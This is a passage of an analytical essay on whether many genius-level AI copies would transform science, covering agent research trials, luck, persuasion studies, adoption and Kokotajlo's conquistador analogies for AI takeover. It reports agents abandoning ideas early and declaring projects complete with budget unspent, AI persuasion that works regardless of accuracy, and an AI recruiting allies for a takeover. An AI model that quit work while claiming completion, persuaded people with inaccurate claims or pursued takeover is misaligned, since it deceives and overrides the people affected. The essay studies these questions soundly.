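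An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work as conference reviewers. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help, so engineering wasn't the problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

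The trouble began when the ideas failed their first tests. On the question about personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Despite having more than 100 hours left, it never changed direction again, and wrote a paper claiming that what it had been looking for did not exist.

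Its tests were too small to justify this. If an experiment can detect a real effect only 30% of the time, a researcher who drops every idea that fails one such experiment will discard 70% of the good ones. The agents started with their most ambitious ideas, so they dropped those first. Copying the agents wouldn't obviously help, because a million copies with the same habit would tend to abandon the same promising ideas.

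An AI reviewer also criticised the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never accepted one. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

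This looks like a lack of persistence, which a simple program can partly fix. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, but its experiments were still too small and it still contributed nothing new. Persistence is therefore easy to add, but the loop didn't give the agent the judgement to abandon a bad approach and try something different.

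Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Newer models may do better, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, which the company had deliberately limited in this kind of research. But the November tests support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

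Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents their questions, which people had already judged worth months of work. Choosing the question is probably harder. OpenAI's model produced its mathematical results of 2026 by working on problems the company gave it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models.

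### What machines have now

Machines wait for instructions, but a million copies that start work as soon as somebody asks are enough for the genius-level argument.

AI agents are partly persistent. A restart loop will keep an agent working for as long as somebody pays for it, and the best agents can often stay on track through well-defined tasks that take a skilled person many hours. But over several days of open-ended work, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study forgot instructions, lost track of their budgets and stuck with approaches that weren't working.

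AI systems don't yet reliably choose well what to work on. Whether this counts against premise 3 depends on the kind of choice. Judging which idea is likely to work is intellectual work, so an AI that does it badly isn't genius-level, and the failure belongs under premise 1. Better models may fix it. Deciding whether a malaria vaccine matters more than a theorem about prime numbers depends on what people value. An AI doesn't need values of its own for that, because people can decide and tell every copy of the AI what they chose.

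Until the models' judgement improves, however, people have to supply it, and there may not be enough people to do so. Suppose an agent can do work that would take a skilled person 12 hours before someone has to decide what it should try next. At ten times human speed, it would need a decision every 72 minutes, or 20 times a day. A million copies would need 20 million decisions a day. If each decision took ten minutes, this would occupy more than 400,000 people working eight-hour days. At 100 times human speed, the copies would need over four million people, or about two fifths of the world's scientists. Each doubling of the work an agent can do between decisions would halve those numbers.

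## Luck: whether many attempts can replace it

A brilliant, driven scientist with sound judgement can still fail through bad luck. Luck takes several forms, and copying a mind a million times affects them differently. *Luck of the draw* decides whether a particular attempt works. Alexander Fleming found penicillin because a stray mould happened to grow on one of his dishes of bacteria. *Luck of timing* decides whether a field is ready for a discovery when someone looks for it. *Luck of position* is the head start that early success gives, as when a scientist wins a grant partly because she won the last one.

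### Where the best paper falls

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations every paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but the number of papers they write each year fully accounts for this. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found the same pattern in films, songs and books.

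Chance isn't everything, however. If all physicists drew their papers from the same lottery, their careers would look much more alike than they do. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's citations as

$$c = Q \times p$$

where *Q* is a personal factor that stays roughly constant throughout a career, and *p* is luck, which follows the same distribution for everyone. In their estimates, the logarithm of *p* has a variance of 0.93 and the logarithm of *Q* a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers. Over a whole career much of the luck averages out. Ranking physicists by *Q* picked out the Nobel winners better than ranking them by total citations, and much better than counting their papers.

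*Q* may not measure talent. Sinatra and colleagues don't know how far it depends on a physicist's education or university, and *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) warns against reading it as ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that talent may not be needed to explain the pattern that *Q* was meant to explain. Misprints that spread from paper to paper suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other reference lists, and a model of random copying can also produce this pattern.

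If we take the model at face value, we can use it to estimate what a larger number of papers would achieve. The table gives the typical citation count of the best paper, calculated from the estimated distribution of luck.

| Papers written | Best paper if *Q* = 1.2 | Best paper if *Q* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 30 | about 270 |
| 10,000 | about 120 | about 990 |
| 1,000,000 | about 320 | about 2,600 |

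Writing ten thousand times as many papers improves the best one only about tenfold. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 would need about 400,000 papers to match the best of 100 by a physicist with a *Q* of 10. The lower rows of the table apply the model far beyond any human career, so they are only illustrative, but they suggest that it matters a lot whether the million copies are geniuses or just competent. Writing more papers helps more when the aim is many good papers rather than one great one, because the number of papers above any fixed standard grows in proportion to the total.

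The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had already proposed something similar, the *equal-odds rule*. On average, each work has the same chance of being a hit, so people who produce more works have proportionately more hits. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as

$$H=\rho T+u$$

where *T* is the number of works, *H* the number of hits, ρ the average hit rate, and *u* whatever makes one person's hit rate differ from another's. They tested it on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon wrote had a correlation of 0.86 with the number that anyone cited at all, but only 0.61 with total citations. Six surgeons had clearly higher hit rates than nearly all the others, while Elsberg, one of the most prolific, had one of the lowest. The odds are therefore equal only on average.

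In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton (2021) concludes from the same reasoning that scientists who want more creative ideas have to risk producing proportionately more bad ones. Since they can't know beforehand which ideas will be good, they have to test them all.

### Ten thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

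$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Suppose a genius has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. Someone who makes 100 attempts in a lifetime has a 9.5% chance of solving it. If copies of a genius-level AI make 10,000 attempts between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.995%, and the expected number of successes is ten. Luck still determines which copy succeeds, but that doesn't matter to whoever owns them all.

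This is the best reason to think that many attempts can replace luck. It depends on *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not being too small. If *p* is one in a billion, a million attempts have only a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success. The attempts must also be independent, use few resources and be easy to check.

If each attempt has probability *p* of success, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a one-in-a-thousand chance means an average of a thousand attempts. At $300 each, the limit Epoch AI set in its Erdős trials, a thousand attempts would cost $300,000, which is not much for a famous theorem. If each attempt needed a $10 million experiment, the total would be $10 billion, and the experiments might have to run one after another.

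Correlation between copies can reduce the benefit of repeated attempts even more. Suppose the model solves 1% of hard problems one time in ten, and can't solve the other 99% at all because it lacks some essential idea. The average success rate is still one in a thousand. But 100 attempts at each problem will solve practically everything in that 1%, and the next 9,900 will add almost nothing. The clustered successes in the Erdős trials look more like this than like independent draws. Owners therefore can't calculate the benefit of a million attempts from the average success rate alone.

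Even independent attempts that take few resources are of little use if nobody can tell which ones worked. If ten of 10,000 attempts are right, a reviewer who accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will pass ten correct answers and about 100 wrong ones. With a million attempts at the same success rate, the reviewer would pass a thousand correct answers and about 10,000 wrong ones, so the proportion doesn't improve. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut the 100 wrong answers to about one, but only if the two reviewers err independently.

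The proof checker Lean can pick out the correct formal proofs from many attempts, but no such test exists for a new theory of inflation or a proposal for preventing crime. If an expert needed a week to assess each proposal, 10,000 of them would take about 200 working years. Copies of the AI could do some of this work, but their verdicts would need checking too.

### Discoveries whose time has come

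Many discoveries have had more than one discoverer. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus. Darwin had kept natural selection largely to himself for about twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in 1858. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected a long list of such cases in 1922 and asked whether inventions are inevitable. They thought a culture produces an invention once it has the parts for it, because there are always enough able people to put them together.

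If others would soon have made the same discovery, a genius brings it forward by only a few years. Newton had calculus about ten years before Leibniz, but the world would have got it just as soon without him, because Leibniz published first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal case, and that many apparent exceptions arise because other scientists abandon their work when they see the answer in print. He still thought genius was real, in the sense that a great scientist takes part in so many multiple discoveries that it would take a large number of lesser scientists to replace them. This view fits the genius-level argument quite well, because it implies that enough lesser scientists could do the work of a genius.

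Multiple discovery also doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable. Simonton argues that chance explains scientific creativity better than either genius or the spirit of the times. Suppose that many scientists each have a small chance of making some discovery that the field is ready for, and that on average μ of them make it. The probability that exactly *k* do is then

$$P(k)=\frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

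| Average number of discoverers | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Several people find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% |

In the first row, two fifths of the discoveries made are multiples, yet more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade. Historians would see the multiples but not the discoveries that nobody made. If real science is like this, many extra minds could quickly make the missing discoveries. That gain would come only once, however, and the second row shows that unless the minds coordinate, about 80% of their discoveries will repeat somebody else's.

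Some people do seem to have been decades ahead of everyone else. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them only in 1900. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, about a century before engineers built one. But their lead did the world little good, because hardly anyone used Mendel's laws for 34 years and Babbage never finished his machine.

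General relativity is a stronger example, since physicists often say it might have taken decades longer without Einstein. But even he relied on other people's work. Commenters on *Einstein's Superpowers* point out that his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with the geometry, and that much of his early success came from explaining puzzling experimental results. One commenter contrasts this with Einstein's last decades, when he tried to unify gravity with electromagnetism while other physicists were still discovering the particles and nuclear forces that his theory left out. He may have been past his best by then, but it is at least as likely that nobody could have solved the problem yet.

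Advocates can reply that enough geniuses would do the groundwork too. Suppose a science advances through ten discoveries, each of which depends on the one before and normally takes ten years. A lone genius who makes only the last discovery five years early shortens the total from 100 years to 95, while geniuses who halve the time for every discovery shorten it to 50. Because small gains add up in this way, we can infer little from the few years that Newton or Darwin saved about what would happen if every scientist were as capable as Newton.

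How far this can go depends on what the groundwork is. In mathematics, geniuses could lay most of it themselves. Grossmann's geometry came from thinking, so faster minds could have produced it sooner. The measurements that Einstein explained, however, needed instruments. If four of the ten years at each step go on building equipment and collecting data, the chain takes at least 40 years however clever the scientists are, so the speed-up is at most 2.5. Reaching the minimum speed-up of six would require cutting the time for equipment and data to 20 months per step.

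### Fame has to be shared

Early success, whatever its cause, makes later success more likely. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* cites a comparison of scientists who had narrowly won or missed a grant. The two groups were presumably about equally good, but the winners later received more than twice as much funding.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested the effect directly by running the same market several times. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 participants on a website called the Music Lab. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters split this second group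 into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

Popular songs were more popular in all eight worlds than among people who chose on their own, and the hits varied from world to world. Both effects were stronger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly. In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the website showed 12,207 participants false rankings that reversed the songs' popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

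Luck plays an even larger role in a well-known simulation from *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018). The simulation placed 1,000 imaginary people on a grid, each with 10 units of capital. Their talent had an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Lucky and unlucky events moved around the grid at random for 40 simulated years. An unlucky event halved the capital of anyone it touched, while a lucky one doubled it with a probability equal to the person's talent. In one run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented person finished with less than one unit. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent in reaching the very top.

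The model's rules largely guarantee this result. Someone with a talent of 0.8 is in the top 2% or 3%, but is only a third more likely than an average person to profit from a lucky event, and no more able to avoid an unlucky one. *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model* (Challet, Pluchino and colleagues, 2019) removed the unlucky events and still found extreme inequality, because repeated doubling magnifies small differences in luck. *The Paradox of Talent* (2023), which simulates tennis tournaments, uses different rules and gets a different result. Talent correlates strongly with rank among the top 200 players as long as it has any influence on matches.

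Most people have middling talent, so they would supply many of the winners even if talent helped a lot. Pluchino and colleagues are therefore also wrong to treat the middling talent of most winners as proof that luck matters more. In 10,000 runs, the winners' talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing this curve by the one for the whole population shows that a person with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to finish first as someone with a talent of 0.6. Pluchino and colleagues acknowledge that talented people have better chances, but they wrongly cite the Music Lab as showing that success had no correlation with quality.

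The simulation's most important limitation for the genius-level argument is that its people stay in one place and wait for luck. Pluchino and colleagues advise real people to meet others and produce more ideas to run into more opportunities, but nobody in their model can do this. Copying a mind enormously increases the number of ideas it can produce and opportunities it can run into.

Copying can't replace luck of position, because position is a share of something limited. The market shares of the 48 songs add up to 100%, and they still would if there were 48 million songs. Similarly, a million brilliant copies can't all be the world's most famous physicist or run the leading company in the same market.

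Much of this rivalry doesn't affect progress, since a cure works just as well whoever gets the credit. But fame also attracts readers, money and laboratory time, and a discovery can be neglected without them, as Mendel's was. AI copies could read everything other copies write, so they would overlook fewer of each other's good ideas. They would still have to compete for the attention of the people who decide which ideas to fund and use, and running more copies wouldn't increase that attention.

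## Charisma, trust and the consent of other people

For a discovery to have an effect, other people have to notice it, believe it and change what they do, and sometimes an official has to allow the change. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, had an effective remedy and good evidence for it, but many of his colleagues still rejected it.

### Semmelweis and the two clinics

In 1846 Semmelweis became first assistant in obstetrics at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. Medical students attended births in the first and midwives in the second. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* puts the death rate in the second clinic at around 3% to 4%. The rate in the first was three times as high, according to *Dr. Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis*, so roughly one mother in ten died there. Women who gave birth in the street did much better than those in the first clinic.

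An official commission blamed foreigners, bad ventilation and dirty linen. Semmelweis tried the birthing position that the midwives used, which made no difference. Then, in 1847, his friend Jakob Kolletschka was cut on the finger during an autopsy and died of an infection with symptoms very like those of the dying mothers. The students in the first clinic came to births straight from dissecting corpses. Semmelweis concluded that their hands carried the disease. He made them wash in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply.

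*Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* describes how other doctors responded. Charles Meigs, an influential obstetrician, asked why a contagion would harm only women around childbirth. Ede Flórián Birly blamed bowel infections, and Carl Braun blamed bad air. Many didn't believe that one simple measure could work, and accepting it also meant admitting that doctors had been killing their own patients.

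Semmelweis made things worse by sulking about his treatment and refusing to publish, according to *Ignaz Semmelweis*. His friends spread his idea by word of mouth but forgot to mention that living patients, as well as corpses, could pass on the disease, which gave his critics an excuse to ignore the rest.

A genius-level AI would have written the paper the same day, left nothing out and answered every critic politely, but it would still have been accusing the same doctors. However, Meigs had asked a fair question, and Semmelweis couldn't answer it properly because nobody yet knew that bacteria cause such infections. Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister supplied much of the missing science over the next twenty years or so. More geniuses might have supplied it sooner, so the apparent failure of persuasion was partly a shortage of research, which AI would relieve.

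Semmelweis also failed because he lacked *charisma*, the ability to move people directly. He lacked *standing* too, meaning the office, reputation or legal authority that makes people take someone seriously before they hear the argument. He ultimately wanted *adoption*, which happens when people and organisations change what they do. A machine might be very charismatic and still have trouble gaining standing or adoption.

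### Charisma at 294 words a reply

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and one built for debating couldn't match professional debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against very skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

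| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 trained for eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. When they returned to debate the AI, it still led by 4.1 points.

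The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did about as well as the coached debaters. This is close to what the genius-level argument assumes, and it suggests that AI minds would have charisma too, at least in short written conversations.

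More speed wouldn't help much, however, because the other person still has to read the replies. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the slowdown cost it 4.2 points. Across the groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling of claims was worth about

$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)}\approx 2.6$$

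points. At that rate, another ten points would take about 540 claims, or nearly 40 a minute for 14 minutes, which nobody could absorb.

This kind of persuasion also doesn't depend much on being right. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. If Semmelweis could have used an AI advocate, Braun could have used one too, and it might have argued just as well for the bad-air theory. Persuasiveness, like fame, depends partly on beating rivals, so much of the advantage disappears when they all use the same models.

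Leading people for years is also different from a 14-minute chat. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and agreeing with a proposal committed them to nothing. A leader has to keep people working after a setback, settle their quarrels and take the blame when things go wrong. The experiments measured none of this, and most of the effect they measured faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new gift.

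An AI could talk to the same people repeatedly. A million copies, each holding 14-minute conversations one after another, could get through 50 million people in about 12 hours. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and the 50 million people would have to agree to talk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many people expected AI to soon become a serious tool for manipulating elections, and that this hadn't happened. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold such conversations, so the lack of past effects is only mildly reassuring.

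### Standing, and what happens when a star dies

Roland Bauerschmidt considered some of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, which he would probably not have done for a stranger. Relying on reputation in this way saves busy people from examining every claim, but it can also protect established ideas from better ones.

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They took the papers from each scientist's last five years as head of a laboratory and used a program that matches papers by topic to find the small field around each paper. This gave 3,076 fields that had lost an eminent scientist. They compared these with 31,142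 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive, matching the scientists by age and their papers by journal, year, number of authors and citations.

After a star scientist died, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the loss. The increase was largest among the most cited papers.

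| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Sudden deaths, which gave the stars no chance to choose their successors, had a similar effect to deaths after a long illness.

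The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the central questions of the star's field, but drew on different literature and cited the star less. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep these people out. Outsiders apparently just didn't want to challenge them. But where a star's former collaborators still controlled grants or journals, fewer outsiders came in after the star died. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

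These results both support and weaken the genius-level argument. An AI needn't worry about its career, so it wouldn't be afraid to challenge a famous professor, and if timidity is most of the problem, AI would solve it. But it would still need editors and funders to take its challenge seriously. Total output in the affected fields also rose by only about 5%, which could be due to chance, so deference to stars seems to change what a field works on much more than how much work gets done. This evidence comes from biomedical research, in which many small groups compete, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields with a different structure.

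Some standing is legal. A brilliant argument doesn't entitle anyone to license a drug, approve a building or spend a hospital's budget. An AI can act through people who have this authority, as a minister's adviser does, but each of them has to agree. Suppose a new treatment needs the approval of ten people, any of whom can block it, and each independently says yes 90% of the time. It is approved only 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35% of the time. If a very persuasive AI cut each person's chance of refusing from 10% to 5%, the figure would rise to 60%, but two treatments in five would still be blocked, however good they were.

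### Adoption at the speed of organisations

Even when nobody objects to an invention, people can take decades to make good use of it. This is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages that move at different speeds: new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and adoption, when people and firms change how they work. New methods may arrive every few months, but they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly.

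Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* include the example of factory electrification. At first, owners mostly replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. This required new buildings and newly trained workers, and it took decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent and expect people and organisations to stay in control of advanced AI, so their argument applies quite directly to AI no cleverer than the best humans. Part of their evidence is that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes these figures and objects that a change can be slow and still be unlike those brought by earlier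 technologies. That is true, and a singularity-scale change can take a few decades.

Slow adoption does make explosive growth much harder to reach, though. Suppose AI eventually multiplies world output by ten. If this takes *T* years, output grows on average by

$$10^{1/T}-1$$

a year. That is 58% over five years, 26% over ten and only 8% over thirty. To reach the 30% threshold, the whole tenfold gain would have to arrive in less than nine years.

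The best American figures on adoption come from a Census Bureau survey that asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until late 2025, it asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". The share of firms that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and this broader question raised the share to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the old question had missed AI in marketing, accounting and administration, and that several early papers had misread the low figures as evidence of slow adoption.

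With the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* reports an analysis of the same survey that puts the overall share at 21.7% in July, up from 17.7% in January. If it kept rising by four percentage points every six months, half of all firms would use AI by early 2030.

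Measuring adoption by the share of firms using AI makes it look slower than it is, because a corner shop counts as much as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the start of the year accounted for 32% of employment. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey showing even more use among individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025.

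But a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts the occasional advertisement with a chatbot. In October The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All had completed the same Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most owners. The history of electric factories would lead us to expect this gap between trying AI and reorganising a business around it. The gap may also reflect the limits of current AI, since firms have less reason to rebuild around a system that still makes mistakes on long tasks. A genius-level AI would give them a much stronger reason to change.

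### Going ahead without everyone

Advocates can reply that anyone who refuses to change will lose out to competitors. If one company designs products in a week and its rival takes a year, the rival will have to change or close. A new company can also organise itself around AI from the start, without having to persuade an old company's managers.

The evidence for this so far is thin. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 68% of the small firms that used AI frequently grew in 2025, compared with 37% of those that used it rarely or never. But growing firms may have more money and energy to try new tools. Competition is also weakest in some of the places where consent matters most, such as hospitals, courts and government offices. For example, the first clinic in Vienna kept delivering babies even though mothers were safer giving birth in the street.

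Some people hardly need anyone's consent to use AI. OpenAI didn't need permission to attack thousands of mathematical problems, and a company can put AI to work in its own laboratories without waiting for the rest of the economy. Research in these areas could speed up long before most firms changed anything. Everyone else would benefit only when they adopted the results, and medicines would still need to go through trials and get regulators' approval.

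More disturbingly, a small group could impose changes on a society that never agreed to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the future of AI, offered counterexamples in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to the claim that nobody can take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro brought down the Aztec and Inca empires within a few years. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a tiny country on the far side of Africa. In Kokotajlo's account, Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and the other two had fewer. Afonso was outnumbered in most of his battles but had completed his plan by 1513. Kokotajlo suggests that if modest advantages in weapons, experience and cunning were enough for these men, AI might not need overwhelming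 ones.

Kokotajlo warned that he wasn't a historian, but after reading more about the period he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall view hadn't changed. The usual objection is that European diseases account for much of the conquistadors' success in the Americas. He replies that disease didn't help Afonso, so it can't have been essential everywhere. His point about Afonso is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Cortés or Pizarro could have won without epidemics.

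Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. They made up nearly all of Cortés's army, and many had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. Gardiner adds in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish recast the conquest as a just war in their letters and memoirs, and people writing to justify themselves had reason to exaggerate their own part. So Cortés didn't need everyone's consent, but he had to find enough people who would rather fight beside him than against him. An AI with the persuasive abilities that Hackenburg and colleagues measured might be good at this, which is a reason to worry.

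Kokotajlo also picked three conquests that succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such attempts fail. Taking power is also different from speeding up progress. The conquests killed or subjugated millions of people and changed who ruled much of the world, but by Hanson's figures the world economy kept growing at its farming-era pace for centuries afterwards.

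## Drudgery, experiment and waiting

After everyone has agreed to an AI's plan, somebody still has to carry it out. Much of the work behind any achievement is drudgery, some of it mental, like cleaning data or fixing code, and some physical, like building equipment, feeding laboratory animals and waiting to see whether they get better. Software should be good at the mental drudgery, but critics of the singularity are mostly thinking of the physical kind.

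### "Not much" happens the next day

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, set out the best-known version of this criticism in 2008. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he accepts that people can probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045. He then supposes that one appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asks what happens the next day.

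Kelly's answer is "not much", but the believers he quotes expect the machine to take over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learn to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and email orders to online laboratories. They expect the proteins to arrive by courier two days after that and assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced devices.

He calls the believers' mistake *thinkism*, the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that thinking can't supply missing data. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because it doesn't contain the answer. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

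Collecting the data then takes time, especially when the subject is alive. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so an experiment on it may take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. An AI could simulate the cell at any speed, but it would have to check the simulation against real cells, and those checks would still run at the cells' pace.

Kelly concludes that readers needn't worry about a singularity in their lifetime. This goes further than his argument, which shows at most that the change can't happen in a day or a year. A singularity-scale change could take a few decades, and Kelly himself hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly.

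Part of the scenario Kelly mocked has since come true. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. It couldn't have worked without that data, which is Kelly's point, but once the data existed, the breakthrough came from using it better.

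### What nobody thought of

Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technology, replies in *Think Twice* (2013) that people often have all the data they need but fail to see what they could do with it. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but as far as historians know, nobody flew in one until 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and more than 1,400 years passed before anyone made gears of similar complexity. Modern science may be missing equally obvious things.

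The balloon is a good example, but some of Anissimov's others are weaker. He puts 2,550 years between Indian inoculation and modern vaccination, but he seems to have mistaken the eighth century AD for the eighth century BC. He also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 42 pixels, or about 168 bits, and suggests that scientific breakthroughs may need less information than we think. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face. Picking one person out of eight billion takes only 33 bits, so a crude picture is enough to identify someone familiar. Scientists trying to work out how cells age can't rely on recognition, because they are looking for something nobody knows yet.

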